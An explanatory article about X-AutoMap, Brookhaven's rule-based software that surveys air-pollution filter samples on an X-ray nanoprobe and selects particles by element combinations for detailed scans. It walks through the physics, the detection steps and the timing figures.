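# X-AutoMap: Brookhaven's automated X-ray scanning of air pollution particles

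## What Brookhaven reported, and how an X-ray microscope maps elements

X-AutoMap is a computer program that runs an X-ray microscope at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre on Long Island, New York. It quickly surveys an air pollution sample, picks out particles whose mix of elements fits a researcher's description, and has the microscope scan only those in detail. On a sample of fine particles from city air, this took about 10 hours, whereas a detailed scan of the whole area would have taken more than 44. The laboratory announced the result in *From 44 Hours to 10* on 13 October 2026.

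By then, *Autonomous X-ray Fluorescence Mapping of Chemically Heterogeneous Systems* (Deleon, Gavrilov and colleagues, 2025) had already described the software publicly. The paper came out on 13 November 2025 as a preprint, before journal review, and *Advanced Intelligent Discovery* has since published it. Of its four authors, Carlos Deleon belonged to the computer science department at Stony Brook University, Peggy O'Day works on environmental science at the University of California, Merced, and Dmitri Gavrilov and Ajith Pattammattel are on the staff of the National Synchrotron Light Source II (NSLS-II), the Brookhaven facility that houses the microscope.

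Deleon joined the project as an undergraduate through a Department of Energy internship programme at its laboratories. According to AZoNano's *Real-Time X-Ray Fluorescence Targeting Accelerates Nanoscale Pollution Particle Characterization* (2026), a reprint of Brookhaven's announcement, he began with the program's graphical interface, building tools to organise and display results, and adapted the microscope's existing control code into an automated sequence. The team tried the program on old data before connecting it to the microscope. After the first successful trial, the laboratory extended his internship, and he later took a job at NSLS-II.

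### Fine particles and their chemistry

PM2.5 refers to airborne particles up to 2.5 micrometres across. A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre, so the largest are about a thirtieth as wide as a human hair, and small enough to reach deep into the lungs. WashU's *Tiny and toxic*, an article on pollution research at Washington University in St. Louis, defines PM2.5 by size alone, so a grain of soil and a shred of metal from a brake disc both count if they are small enough, though they have little else in common.

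Brookhaven National Laboratory cites an estimate that links fine particles to 7 million premature deaths a year. It explains that a particle's toxicity depends on its detailed chemical makeup. A single filter holds thousands of particles whose makeup varies.

A chemist can dissolve a whole filter and measure how much iron was on it, but the result is an average over every particle, and very different samples can give the same average. Iron inside a silicon-rich mineral grain probably blew in as soil, while iron with no silicon near it is more likely to have come from traffic or a furnace. Once the filter is dissolved, nobody can tell the two apart. In a report on electron microscopy, researchers working for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also argued for examining particles one at a time, because their size, shape and chemistry can reveal emission sources that bulk analysis cannot.

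### X-ray fluorescence

The microscope identifies elements by X-ray fluorescence (XRF), the X-rays that atoms give off when an X-ray beam strikes them. An atom's electrons occupy shells, and the nucleus holds those in the innermost shell most tightly. Fluorescence happens in three steps.

1. An X-ray from the beam hits an atom and ejects an electron from an inner shell, leaving a gap.
2. An electron from a shell further out drops into the gap.
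3. The electron that dropped now has less energy than before, and the atom can release the difference as a new X-ray.

The energy of that new X-ray identifies the element, because the spacing between shells differs between elements. In iron, removing an electron from the innermost shell takes about 7.11 kiloelectronvolts (keV), and removing one from the next shell takes about 0.71 keV. When an electron falls from the second shell to the first, the atom emits the difference, 6.40 keV. The corresponding X-ray has an energy of 3.69 keV for calcium and 1.74 keV for silicon. All three energies are within about 1 percent of 0.0102 × (*Z* − 1)² keV, where *Z* is the number of protons in the nucleus (26 for iron, 20 for calcium, 14 for silicon).

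The method detects some elements better than others. The beam must carry enough energy to eject an inner electron. Deleon and colleagues used a 12 keV beam, which can eject electrons from the innermost shell of elements up to arsenic. Light elements are harder to detect because their atoms usually release the spare energy by ejecting a second electron instead of an X-ray. Roughly one gap in three produces an X-ray in iron, but only about one in twenty does in silicon. The X-rays from carbon and oxygen are also so low in energy that they seldom reach an ordinary detector. Soot, which is mostly carbon and makes up a large part of urban PM2.5, is therefore nearly undetectable by this method unless it carries metals.

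### From a spectrum to an elemental map

The microscope maps fluorescence by focusing the beam to a tiny spot and measuring the sample one point at a time. At each point, a detector records the energy of every X-ray that reaches it. This produces a spectrum, a count of X-rays at each energy, with peaks at the energies emitted by the elements in that spot. Deleon and colleagues used a silicon detector with four sensing elements, set at right angles to the incoming beam.

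Motors then shift the sample slightly and the detector records another spectrum. This repeats row by row until every point in the area has a full spectrum. An elemental map shows the strength of one element's signal at each point, so a single scan yields iron, calcium and silicon maps that line up exactly.

Researchers can turn spectra into maps in two ways. The more careful method fits a model of all the overlapping peaks to each spectrum to calculate how much each element contributed. The quicker method adds up the X-rays in a narrow range of energies around an element's peak, which can include X-rays from other elements. For example, manganese has a secondary peak within 0.1 keV of iron's main one. Deleon and colleagues used the quick maps to choose which particles to scan.

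Step size, the distance between neighbouring measured points, is one of two settings that determine a map's quality and how long it takes to make. A particle 500 nanometres (half a micrometre) wide is about one point across at a step of 500 nanometres, so it appears as a single bright pixel. At a step of 50 nanometres it is about ten points across, and the map can show whether iron and calcium are mixed throughout the particle or sit at opposite ends. Steps much smaller than the beam's spot add little detail because neighbouring measurements overlap.

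Dwell time is how long the beam measures each point. X-rays arrive at random, so a point that yields 100 counts has an uncertainty of about 10 percent, and halving that uncertainty takes four times as long. Faint traces therefore need long dwell times. Arenholz, the director of NSLS-II, gives an example from the same microscope, which researchers used to look for tiny clusters of gallium atoms in silicon. Detecting a cluster of 3,000 atoms took one second at a single point, while a cluster of 650 atoms took 25 seconds.

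For a square area of side *L*, step size *s* and dwell time *t*, the measuring time is (*L*/*s*)² × *t*, so halving the step quadruples the time. Deleon and colleagues give the example of a square of 10 by 10 micrometres, at most a tenth the width of a grain of table salt, scanned in 10-nanometre steps. The scan has 1,000 rows of 1,000 points, or one million measurements, which they estimate would take several hours of instrument time.

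The table applies the formula to that square. The first two rows use the settings Deleon and colleagues chose for the coarse scan, a quick survey, and the fine scan, a detailed follow-up. The last row assumes the fine scan's dwell time. All the times exclude motor movement.

| Scan of a 10 × 10 micrometre square | Step size | Dwell time | Points | Measuring time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse scan | 500 nm | 5 ms | 400 | 2 seconds |
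| Fine scan | 50 nm | 10 ms | 40,000 | about 7 minutes |
| One-million-point example | 10 nm | 10 ms | 1,000,000 | about 2 hours 47 minutes |

### The synchrotron and its scarce hours

The microscope draws its X-rays from a synchrotron because focusing a beam to a spot tens of nanometres wide discards most of it, and an ordinary X-ray tube is too dim to begin with. A synchrotron is a ring-shaped machine in which electrons circulate at nearly the speed of light. Magnets bend the electrons' path, and they give off intense X-rays as they turn. The X-rays leave the ring along channels called beamlines, each with its own instrument at the end. The Brookhaven ring is 792 metres around and has 29 beamlines in operation, with room for 58 (Arenholz, 2026, *Welcome to NSLS-II*).

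X-AutoMap runs on one of them, the Hard X-ray Nanoprobe (HXN). Hard X-rays have high energy, so they penetrate further into a sample. Pattammattel, Root and colleagues report in *Trace-Level Nanoscale Chemical Mapping in Complex Environmental Matrices* that nanoprobes of this class resolve details down to about 10 nanometres, probe micrometres deep into a sample, and detect as few as several hundred atoms of an element. They used HXN to study how arsenic-bearing particles from mine waste, each under 500 nanometres across, oxidise and release their arsenic.

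Pollution researchers share the instrument with scientists in many other fields. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Hard X-ray Nanoprobe* lists studies of subjects including earbud batteries, coal ash, transistors, single bacteria and mercury in mongoose brains. Teams apply in rounds with fixed deadlines for beamtime, the hours a facility allots them on an instrument. One round closed on 31 May 2026, according to Brookhaven's *Issue Archives*.

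Many applicants get less time than they request, or none. In the 2024 fiscal year, Arenholz reports, researchers requested about 230,000 hours at NSLS-II, 2.6 times the roughly 88,000 they used. They submitted more than 3,000 proposals, and the facility ran just over 1,100. The hours used average about 3,000 a year for each of the 29 beamlines. In that time, a beamline could scan about 70 samples at 44 hours each, or about 300 at 10 hours each.

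HXN's ratio may be quite different, because demand varies widely between instruments. Advanced Light Source's *General User Proposal Score Statistics* shows that in the first half of 2026 the synchrotron in Berkeley, California, granted 94 percent of the time requested on one infrared beamline, 54 percent on a soft X-ray microscope and 27 percent on a beamline for studying surfaces. Demand at Brookhaven has not obviously eased since 2024, and ten more beamlines are on the way there. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Users' Meeting Turns Insights into Impacts* (2026) describes a spring 2026 meeting where Arenholz again pointed to strong demand.

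### Choosing particles by eye

Scanning everything at high resolution is impractical, so researchers scan selectively. In most experiments, according to Deleon and colleagues, a person chooses the areas. The microscope first makes a coarse survey. A scientist looks over the resulting maps and marks a rectangle, known as a region of interest, around each spot that deserves attention. The microscope then scans those rectangles at high resolution.

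The X-AutoMap paper describes two problems with this practice, the first of which is the time it takes. Brookhaven's announcement describes scientists locating and scanning particles by hand across a large sample, often for several days. Someone has to be there day and night to read each survey and set up the next scan, and deciding what to scan uses up the allotted microscope time.

They also complain that the choice is subjective, because it depends on the experience and interests of whoever is looking. A scientist who favours large, bright particles will scan those in detail, whatever else is on the filter. Pollution samples make the task harder still, because the telling feature is often a combination, such as one element present where another is absent. Spotting that by eye requires comparing several maps at once, and Deleon and colleagues warn that such patterns are easy to miss.

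Both complaints are plausible, but the preprint contains no measurement of either. Deleon and colleagues did not time an operator doing the same job or give two operators the same survey to see how far their choices agreed. So far, the case for automation rests on the experience of people who run the instrument. Pattammattel, a scientist at HXN and Deleon's mentor, wanted to put expert knowledge into a computer model and let the microscope work "without requiring a human to steer the experiment", as AZoNano quotes him. Researchers still exercise judgement under that plan, but they do so beforehand, when they write down which combinations of elements the program should look for.

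## How the software decides which particles to scan closely

X-AutoMap first finds the bright spots in each elemental map with ordinary image processing. It then uses rules written by a researcher to choose which combinations of spots to scan finely. Neither step uses machine learning, so the program needs no training examples, and anyone can trace a choice to a setting or a rule.

The program handles one tile at a time. A tile is a square of up to 25 by 25 micrometres, the largest area the microscope can cover in one scan. The scan points are 500 nanometres apart, so a full tile gives a map of about 50 by 50 pixels. The largest PM2.5 particle is about five pixels wide on this map, and many particles fit inside a single pixel.

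### Preparing the maps

X-AutoMap uses the quick kind of elemental map, which needs no fitting. For each element, the researcher sets an energy window, the range of X-ray energies that will count as that element, and the program saves one image.

Dilation then enlarges the bright spots in each image. *Eroding and Dilating*, a tutorial for OpenCV, the free image-processing library that X-AutoMap uses, describes a small shape called the kernel that slides across the image. The pixel at the kernel's centre takes the highest value under it. Deleon and colleagues do not give the size of their kernel, but a common choice is 3 by 3 pixels, which turns one bright pixel into a square of nine. The table shows the effect of dilation on a row of eight pixels with two bright spots.

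| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before dilation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| After dilation | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The team used dilation to bring out faint or fragmented signals. Dilation enlarges each spot without making it brighter. A larger spot is easier to detect, and the fragments of a broken spot join up.

Dilation also enlarges noise. If empty areas of the filter averaged one X-ray count per pixel, about nine of a tile's 2,500 pixels would reach five or more counts by chance. Dilation would turn each of them into a square 1.5 micrometres wide, as big as many real particles.

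### Finding the spots

To separate spots from background, a program needs a threshold, the brightness above which a pixel counts as part of a spot. One threshold rarely suits a whole map. If it is too low, the program counts patches of background as spots, and if it is too high, the program misses faint particles. SimpleBlobDetector, the OpenCV routine that the team chose, tries a series of thresholds, as OpenCV's *cv::SimpleBlobDetector Class Reference* describes.

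1. The routine makes several black-and-white copies of the map, each with a higher threshold than the last.
2. In each copy, it finds every patch of connected white pixels and calculates the patch's centre.
3. It compares the centres across all the copies and treats those that lie close together as one blob.
4. It estimates a final centre and size for each blob.

Filters can then discard blobs that are too large, too small, too dark or the wrong shape. One shape filter uses circularity, which is 4π × area ÷ perimeter². A circle scores 1, a square scores about 0.79, and long or ragged outlines score lower. Users can switch each filter on or off.

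The routine's default settings look for dark, round blobs, so they are wrong for elemental maps, where particles are bright and often irregular. Debian's copy of *detect_blob.cpp*, a sample program that comes with OpenCV, gives an idea of typical values. Its thresholds rise from 10 to 210 in steps of 10, on a brightness scale that runs to 255, and a blob has to appear in at least two of the 21 copies. A spot with a brightness of 45 would qualify because it appears at thresholds of 10, 20, 30 and 40, but one with a brightness of 15 would be rejected because it appears only at 10.

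The size settings in that sample would suit photographs better than pollution maps. The sample sets a minimum distance of 10 pixels between blobs, which is 5 micrometres on a coarse scan, so the routine could treat two neighbouring particles as one. The minimum area is 25 pixels, or 6.25 square micrometres, although the sample leaves this filter off. If it were on, it would reject every PM2.5 particle in an undilated map, because a round particle 2.5 micrometres across covers only 4.9 square micrometres. Dilation would bring the largest ones over the limit, but a particle 1 micrometre across would still cover only about 16 pixels.

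Deleon and colleagues do not list their own values in the paper. They mention "adaptive" thresholding, which normally means that the cutoff varies with the brightness of the surrounding pixels, but give no formula for it.

### From blobs to scan targets

SimpleBlobDetector gives a centre and a size for each blob, but the microscope needs the edges of a rectangle, so X-AutoMap draws a standard box around each blob. The simplest method extends the box from the blob's centre by half the blob's width in each direction. For example, a blob six pixels wide, centred seven pixels from the left and bottom edges of the tile, would get a box from (2, 2) to (5, 5) in micrometres.

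The program then uses the researcher's rules to compare the boxes from different maps. The rule Fe AND Cr selects places where an iron (Fe) box overlaps a chromium (Cr) box. Cr NOT Si selects chromium boxes with no silicon (Si) box over them. Researchers can also chain the terms, as in Fe AND Cr NOT Si. Finally, the program merges overlapping boxes so that the microscope does not scan the same spot once for each element.

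Suppose the program has found three boxes in a tile, with these corners in micrometres:

- iron, from (2, 2) to (5, 5)
- calcium, from (4, 4) to (7, 7)
- silicon, from (10, 10) to (13, 13)

The rule is Fe AND Ca NOT Si. Two boxes overlap if each one starts before the other ends, both horizontally and vertically. The iron box runs from 2 to 5 in both directions and the calcium box from 4 to 7, so they overlap in a square from (4, 4) to (5, 5). The silicon box starts at 10, beyond both, so the program selects the spot.

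If merging produces the smallest rectangle that contains both boxes, the target runs from (2, 2) to (7, 7). A fine scan of this target has 100 rows of 100 points and takes 100 seconds, not counting motor movement. Other rules would give different targets from the same three boxes.

| Rule | What the program selects |
|---|---|
| Fe AND Ca NOT Si | The iron and calcium boxes, merged |
| Fe AND Si | Nothing, because the boxes do not overlap |
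| Fe NOT Ca | Nothing, because calcium overlaps the only iron box |
| Si NOT Fe | The silicon box |

Real samples are more crowded, so the order of the steps can change the result. If the silicon box instead ran from (6, 6) to (9, 9), it would overlap the calcium box but not the iron box. The spot would still pass if the program checked for silicon only where iron and calcium overlap, but it would fail if the program first merged the iron and calcium boxes and then checked the whole rectangle. Deleon and colleagues write that the program filters and merges boxes using the rules, which fits either order.

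### Why the rules use combinations of elements

Deleon and colleagues argue that which elements occur together or apart often matters more than the brightness or shape that a simpler program could use to choose spots to scan. Patterns in the elements can mark a boundary between two minerals, a chemical change across a sample, or contamination from human activity.

The argument holds up well for air pollution. The brightness of a spot in an iron map depends largely on how much iron the beam passes through, so a large soil grain with a little iron throughout can appear brighter than a tiny fragment of steel. Shape helps little when the largest particle is five pixels wide. Experts also look for similar combinations of elements when they compare maps by eye, so the rules are easy to write and to dispute.

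Brightness still matters because the rules apply only to blobs that the program has already found. If a particle is too faint in the calcium map, the program does not count it as containing calcium.

### What "iron and calcium without silicon" assumes

In their test on city air, Deleon and colleagues used rules that gave priority to regions where the maps showed iron and calcium but no silicon. They considered particles with this composition likely to be man-made.

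Silicon is the marker for soil here because it is the most common element in the Earth's crust after oxygen and most soil minerals contain it. Vehicle exhaust can contain calcium from motor oil additives and iron from engine wear.

The rule is a guess about a particle's origin, and it can be wrong. Ankerite, a natural carbonate mineral, contains iron and calcium but no silicon, so the software would classify a grain of it as man-made. It would also miss cement dust and ash from coal-fired power stations, which are man-made but contain silicon. The team did not use another method to check where the selected particles came from.

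Silicon is also hard to rule out. Few silicon atoms release their spare energy as X-rays, and the coarse scan spends only 5 milliseconds on each point, so a small amount of silicon may leave no detectable blob. NOT Si therefore means only that the program found no silicon blob, and the particle may still contain silicon.

The team collected the particles on Teflon filters and mounted them on silicon windows for the scan. Teflon contains no silicon, so the windows are probably the source of the silicon background that the researchers describe. They report that their rules helped keep the microscope away from areas where this background dominated. For that to work, the silicon threshold has to be set so that the program doesn't count the background as one large blob. Otherwise, NOT Si would exclude every particle on top of it.

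The paper gives examples of rules but doesn't list all those used for the city air scans. "Iron and calcium without silicon" was probably not the only rule, because some of the particles that the microscope scanned in detail had all three elements mixed together. Another rule may have selected them, or the coarse scan may have missed their silicon. The team has published the program's source code on GitHub, a site for sharing software.

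### When a match is false

Two elements can be in different particles even when their boxes match. In the iron and calcium example, each box is 3 micrometres wide. If the program used a 3-by-3 kernel, dilation added half a micrometre on every side, so the real spots would be 2 micrometres wide. If the spots are round, with centres at (3.5, 3.5) and (5.5, 5.5), the centres are 2.83 micrometres apart and 0.83 micrometres of bare filter separates the spots. The boxes still match, but a fine scan would show two particles with about 16 empty points between them.

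Dilation makes this error more common, but it can also happen without dilation, because a round spot doesn't fill the corners of its box. For example, if two round spots are each 3 micrometres wide, and one is centred 2.5 micrometres to the right of the other and 2.5 micrometres above it, their boxes overlap at the corners even though the spots are about half a micrometre apart.

Comparing the original maps pixel by pixel, with no boxes or dilation, would avoid both errors. It would not help with the smallest particles, since two specks less than 500 nanometres apart can share a pixel, and only a finer scan can separate them.

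A false match does fairly little harm, because the microscope then scans the spot in detail. That scan may waste some time, but it can also be useful, since particles that have stuck together without mixing may be of interest too. Deleon and colleagues found iron beside calcium and silicon, largely unmixed, in some of their fine scans. But reporting the number of matches from the coarse scan as the number of particles that contain both elements could be misleading.

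#### Neighbours that merge

Dilation can also join separate particles within one element's map. With a 3-by-3 kernel, every spot grows by one pixel on each side, so two spots with two empty pixels between them touch after dilation. On a coarse scan, those two pixels span 1 micrometre. Spots with three empty pixels between them stay separate.

Trying many thresholds does not separate the merged spots. In the earlier table's row of pixels, the spots have values of 9 and 7. Any threshold below 7 gives one long blob, and any threshold from 7 up to 9 gives only the brighter spot. The microscope would still scan both particles if the box were large enough, but a count of blobs would be too low.

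Less dilation would keep neighbouring particles separate but lose more faint and broken spots, so the best kernel depends on how densely the particles cover the filter.

#### Signals that leak between maps

Energy windows can produce a match even when one of the elements is absent. Potassium's main peak is at 3.31 keV, but it has a weaker one at 3.59 keV, only 0.1 keV below calcium's main peak. The detector blurs each peak by about that much, so some of potassium's X-rays fall inside the calcium window.

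About a tenth of potassium's X-rays belong to the weaker peak, so a spot that yields 1,000 X-rays from potassium could add up to 100 to the calcium map. If the calcium threshold were 50, the program would find a calcium blob where the potassium is. A particle of iron and potassium would then satisfy Fe AND Ca without containing any calcium. Wood smoke is rich in potassium, so the overlap is a realistic concern in city air. The overlap between manganese and iron can cause the same error, and X-rays from another element counted in the silicon window could make NOT Si reject a particle that has no silicon.

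*XRF-Mapper*, a guide to the mapping software of the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron near Chicago, cautions that the energy-window method is fast but may give incorrect results. Fitting the spectra can divide the X-rays between elements whose peaks overlap. In *PyXRF*, Li, Yan and colleagues present NSLS-II's own fitting software, which they developed for HXN and other beamlines.

Deleon and colleagues do not explain why they chose targets from unfitted maps. They probably did it for speed, and a 5-millisecond measurement may also collect too few X-rays for a reliable fit. The same detection steps could be applied to fitted maps. Researchers can also fit the spectra from the fine scans afterwards, which would reveal a false calcium signal in any particle the microscope had scanned but would not recover a particle excluded because of a false silicon signal.

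### Tuning the settings

The thresholds, area limits and rules all have to suit the sample. Deleon and colleagues first adjusted the settings on archived scans, so mistakes would not waste beamtime. They tried several detection algorithms on these scans and chose SimpleBlobDetector because it handled noise well and they could adapt it to different signals. They also found dilation and adjustable thresholds critical for PM2.5, whose particles are sparse and varied. The team published no scores for the algorithms they rejected, so readers cannot judge how close their performance was to SimpleBlobDetector's.

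The program's graphical interface lets a researcher do the same kind of tuning without writing code. The researcher changes the brightness and area limits, or tries a different rule, and the interface draws the resulting boxes over the elemental maps. Some errors, such as a box around empty filter or one box around two obvious particles, are then easy to spot before the microscope scans those areas closely. A false match between elements is harder to notice, because the preview uses the same coarse maps as the rule.

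The team used the interface both before and during sessions at the microscope. Researchers can change the settings partway through a session and submit new scans, which the team found especially useful when moving to a part of the sample with a different signal. Deleon and colleagues report that the choice of targets remained stable over a range of settings, but they do not say how wide the range was or how much the targets changed. The need to retune between regions suggests that the settings matter considerably. The team hopes that later versions will adjust the thresholds automatically during a run.

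Tuning by eye brings back some of the subjectivity the program was meant to remove, because a scientist can adjust the limits until the boxes land on the particles he or she already favours. But the preferences are now explicit, which is an advantage over manual selection. If the scientist saves the settings and rules with the coarse maps, a colleague can rerun the program, get the same boxes, and see what a different rule would have chosen.

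## How the microscope runs without an operator

After a researcher sets the rules and thresholds and someone types the command to start the run, nobody needs to be at the controls. X-AutoMap runs the microscope in a loop, surveying one tile, scanning the chosen particles in it, and moving on to the next.

### Working in tiles

X-AutoMap scans larger areas as a grid of neighbouring tiles because the piezo motors that move the sample during a scan have a limited reach. At HXN, each tile can be at most 25 by 25 micrometres. The motors contain a material that stretches slightly under a voltage, and they can position a sample to within nanometres. Deleon and colleagues typically cover between 100 by 100 micrometres (16 tiles) and 200 by 200 micrometres (64 tiles). They used the larger size for the city air sample.

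A particle on the border between two tiles appears partly in each. If particles land at random and the tiles do not overlap, about 8 percent of particles 1 micrometre wide will lie across a border, and about 19 percent of those 2.5 micrometres wide. The program may reject both parts of a split particle as too small. A rule such as Fe AND Ca would also fail if the iron were in one tile and the calcium in the next.

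The paper describes the tiles as adjacent and mentions no overlap. Overlapping them by 2.5 micrometres would put every PM2.5 particle wholly inside at least one tile, but the larger area would then need 81 tiles instead of 64.

### One tile, step by step

1. **Coarse scan.** The microscope surveys the tile, which takes about 12.5 seconds of measuring time if the tile is full size.
2. **End signal.** When the scan finishes, a value changes in EPICS (Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System), the software that connects the motors and detectors to the beamline's computers. X-AutoMap monitors this value and starts the next step when it changes.
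3. **Detection.** The program saves a map for each element, finds the blobs and applies the researcher's rules.
4. **Instructions.** The program writes the targets to a JSON file, a plain-text list of named values that both people and software can read. The file gives the motor positions, the size of each scan, the detector settings and notes that identify the data.
5. **Submission.** The program sends these instructions to the Bluesky Queue Server, which keeps a list of scans and runs them one after another.
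6. **Fine scans.** The microscope scans each target in detail.
7. **Next tile.** When the last fine scan is done, the loop starts again on the neighbouring tile.

To write the instructions, the program converts positions on the map into motor positions. The target in the earlier example runs from (2, 2) to (7, 7) in micrometres, measured from the corner of the tile. If that corner is at (50, 75) on the motors' scale, the fine scan runs from (52, 77) to (57, 82).

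The fine scans are fly scans, in which the detector records while the sample moves steadily rather than stopping at every point. At one 50-nanometre step every 10 milliseconds, the sample moves at 5 micrometres per second, so each row of this target takes one second. If the motors needed even 10 milliseconds to stop and settle at each point, the scan would take twice as long.

### The queue

Bluesky is free software for running experiments. NSLS-II developed it, and synchrotrons around the world now use it. A researcher writes an experiment as a plan, which is a series of steps such as moving a motor and then reading a detector. Bluesky carries out the steps by sending commands to the hardware, often through EPICS. According to Bluesky's *Introduction*, most people still use it interactively, typing plans one by one or running a script that contains several. Someone who types plans one by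 one has to be there when each scan ends.

The Queue Server lets the microscope continue through a list of plans on its own. *Bluesky Queue Server for Beamline Control at NSLS-II*, by Gavrilov, Caswell and colleagues, describes how other programs can add, move or remove plans at any time, even during a scan. Gavrilov also co-wrote the X-AutoMap paper.

The Queue Server runs separately from the programs that send it work. If X-AutoMap crashed at night, the microscope could still finish the fine scans already in the queue, and somebody could restart X-AutoMap without interrupting them. Once those scans finished, the microscope would sit idle until X-AutoMap was restarted, because nothing would be adding new tiles.

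A failed scan can cause a longer interruption because the queue normally stops when a plan fails. Gavrilov and colleagues note that users can set it to ignore failures, but that option is off in a sample status report from Gavrilov (2024), in *Bluesky Queue Server*. Stopping could waste most of a night over one bad scan, while continuing could repeat the same fault on every remaining target. The X-AutoMap paper does not specify which setting the team used. In either case, the server keeps a history of the plans it has run, including error messages, so the team can find out what went wrong.

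Dividing the work this way also makes the detection step replaceable, because the microscope needs only a list of rectangles and settings, regardless of how a program produces them. EcoPortal's *Científicos de Brookhaven desarrollan herramienta para optimizar el análisis de partículas contaminantes* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, quotes the developers as saying that a more sophisticated model could replace the rules without a redesign of the whole system.

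### How long a tile takes

Deleon and colleagues report that the microscope typically begins fine scanning less than a minute after the coarse scan ends, and that a whole tile, including the coarse scan and all the fine scans, typically takes less than 10 minutes.

The shorter time probably doesn't include the fine scans, because measuring a single target 5 micrometres square takes 100 seconds. The paper's wording is ambiguous, describing the time as running from the end of the coarse scan to "fine scan execution".

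Finding blobs in an image of 2,500 pixels should take a computer a fraction of a second, so most of that minute probably goes to saving files, passing messages and positioning the sample. The delay adds up to about an hour at most over 64 tiles. A scientist who spent five minutes studying each survey would add more than five hours.

The time for a tile depends mainly on how many targets the program finds. If the handover takes a full minute, a tile with about five targets, each 5 micrometres square, would take 10 minutes. A tile with ten would take about 18 minutes, and an empty one little more than a minute. At an average of 10 minutes each, 64 tiles would take just under 11 hours, close to the total the team reports.

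### When the loop stops

Researchers can set the loop to stop after it has covered a certain area, run for a certain time, or scanned a certain number of regions. For the city air sample, the team chose a target for the area covered.

The choice affects how well the results represent the sample. With a target area, the microscope surveys every tile, but nobody knows in advance exactly how long the run will take. A time limit fits a team's allotted beamtime but can leave part of the sample unexamined. At 10 minutes a tile, a five-hour limit would end the run after 30 of the 64 tiles. A limit on the number of regions can also leave tiles unexamined, because a few crowded tiles at the start could use it up. If particles are spread unevenly across the filter, both limits would overrepresent the part where the loop began.

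Surveying the whole area before any fine scanning would reduce this problem, because the program could rank every candidate and start with the best. The coarse scans of all 64 tiles need only about 13 minutes of measuring time. The paper is inconsistent about whether the team surveyed the whole area first. Its results section describes an initial coarse survey of the full 200 by 200 micrometres, while its methods section describes finishing each tile before surveying the next. The team probably worked tile by tile, because the methods section is more detailed and matches the reported time per tile.

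### Overnight and interactive runs

The team left the system running overnight with little supervision. At 10 minutes a tile, a 10-hour night covers about 60 tiles, nearly all of the larger area. Deleon and colleagues describe the system as stable over several sessions, but they do not report how long it ran unattended or how often someone had to intervene.

Poor settings could waste a night even if the equipment worked. If a threshold were so low that the program treated the background as one large blob, the microscope might scan entire tiles in detail, at about 42 minutes per tile. If the threshold were too high, the program would find no targets, and the run could end after little more than an hour with only coarse maps. The paper does not describe an alarm for either problem.

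Researchers can catch such mistakes in the interactive mode by previewing the boxes and changing the settings during the session. They could reasonably check the first few tiles this way and then leave the microscope to run overnight. Afterwards, the program's graphical interface can combine the coarse and fine maps and overlay the boxes, so researchers can check what the microscope scanned and what it skipped.

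### Automated or autonomous?

Automation means carrying out set steps without a person, while autonomy means choosing what to do next. NERSC's *A New Age of Electron Microscopy* describes how researchers at the Molecular Foundry, a laboratory in Berkeley, California, automated an electron microscope with software that can focus it, take an image, move the sample and repeat. The software can produce a large map this way without interpreting any of the images to decide where to go next.

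X-AutoMap uses the results of each coarse scan to determine where the microscope goes next, which engineers call a closed loop. Two samples with the same settings would get different fine scans, without anyone having to choose them. But people still make most of the decisions that shape the experiment.

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Which elements to map, and their energy windows | Researcher |
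| Which combinations of elements to look for | Researcher |
| Brightness and area thresholds | Researcher |
| Step sizes and dwell times | Researcher |
| Which area to cover, and when to stop | Researcher |
| Which spots in a tile match the rules | Program |
| Where each fine scan starts and ends | Program |
| When to start the next scan or tile | Program |

The program does not revise the researcher's criteria, even after finding an unexpected particle, or skip ahead to a more promising part of the filter. EcoPortal reports that the system recognises only the particles it has instructions to look for and misses new compounds.

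The word "autonomous" in the paper's title therefore fits the choice of targets within a tile, but "automated" better describes the experiment as a whole. The headline of Brookhaven National Laboratory's announcement uses "automation". A researcher who already knows what to look for can leave the microscope to find it, but the system won't discover what is interesting about a sample.

In Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Automatically Steering Experiments Toward Scientific Discovery*, research group leader Kevin Yager recalls that the scientists designing NSLS-II's beamlines wanted "intelligent exploration" as well as faster measurements. Other facilities are working towards the same goal in stages. O'Gallagher, writing for the Advanced Light Source, describes a robot that automates measurements on one of its beamlines, a step towards having AI decide what to measure. At Argonne National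 Laboratory, an AI agent has already used live X-ray images to choose where to scan next on a computer chip, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026).

At present, what the microscope finds in one tile does not affect how X-AutoMap treats the next. Deleon and colleagues want to make the program more autonomous by adding Bayesian models, which update probability estimates as new measurements arrive. If several tiles in one part of the filter were rich in a rare type of particle, such a model could direct the microscope to search nearby before continuing elsewhere.

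## What the 44 hours and the 10 hours measure

The 44 hours is a calculated time for a uniform scan, which covers the whole sample area in detail. The 10 hours is roughly how long X-AutoMap actually took. Both figures measure data collection, not the time a scientist would take to choose the particles by hand.

### The 44 hours

Deleon and colleagues do not show their working, but their scan settings reproduce the figure. The area measured 200 by 200 micrometres.

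1. At one point every 50 nanometres, a row 200 micrometres long has 4,000 points.
2. The area has 4,000 such rows, which makes 16 million points.
3. At 10 milliseconds a point, the measurements take 160,000 seconds, or 44.4 hours.

The team writes that a uniform scan "would require" more than 44 hours, which also suggests that nobody ran one.

The number of hours depends heavily on the step size. At 25-nanometre steps, the uniform scan would take about 178 hours, but detailed scans of the selected particles would also take four times as long. The ratio between the two times would barely change, so it is a better measure of the benefit than the hours saved.

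### The 10 hours

The coarse scan accounts for very little of the total time. At 500-nanometre steps, the area has 400 rows of 400 points, or 160,000 points. At 5 milliseconds each, they take 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. That is 0.5% of the uniform scan's time, because the coarse scan measures a hundredth as many points and spends half as long on each.

Subtracting 800 seconds from 10 hours leaves 35,200 seconds, enough for about 3.5 million points at the fine scan's 10 milliseconds per point. The fine scans therefore covered at most about 22 percent of the surveyed area, a share called the selected fraction (*f*). The true value is probably lower, since the microscope also spends time moving between measurements.

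Deleon and colleagues call the 10 hours "total scan time" in one passage and "high-resolution acquisition time" in another, which leaves a small uncertainty. If the figure covers only the fine scans, the upper limit rises to 22.5 percent.

Divided among 64 tiles, 10 hours is 9 minutes 22 seconds each, which fits the team's figure of under 10 minutes a tile.

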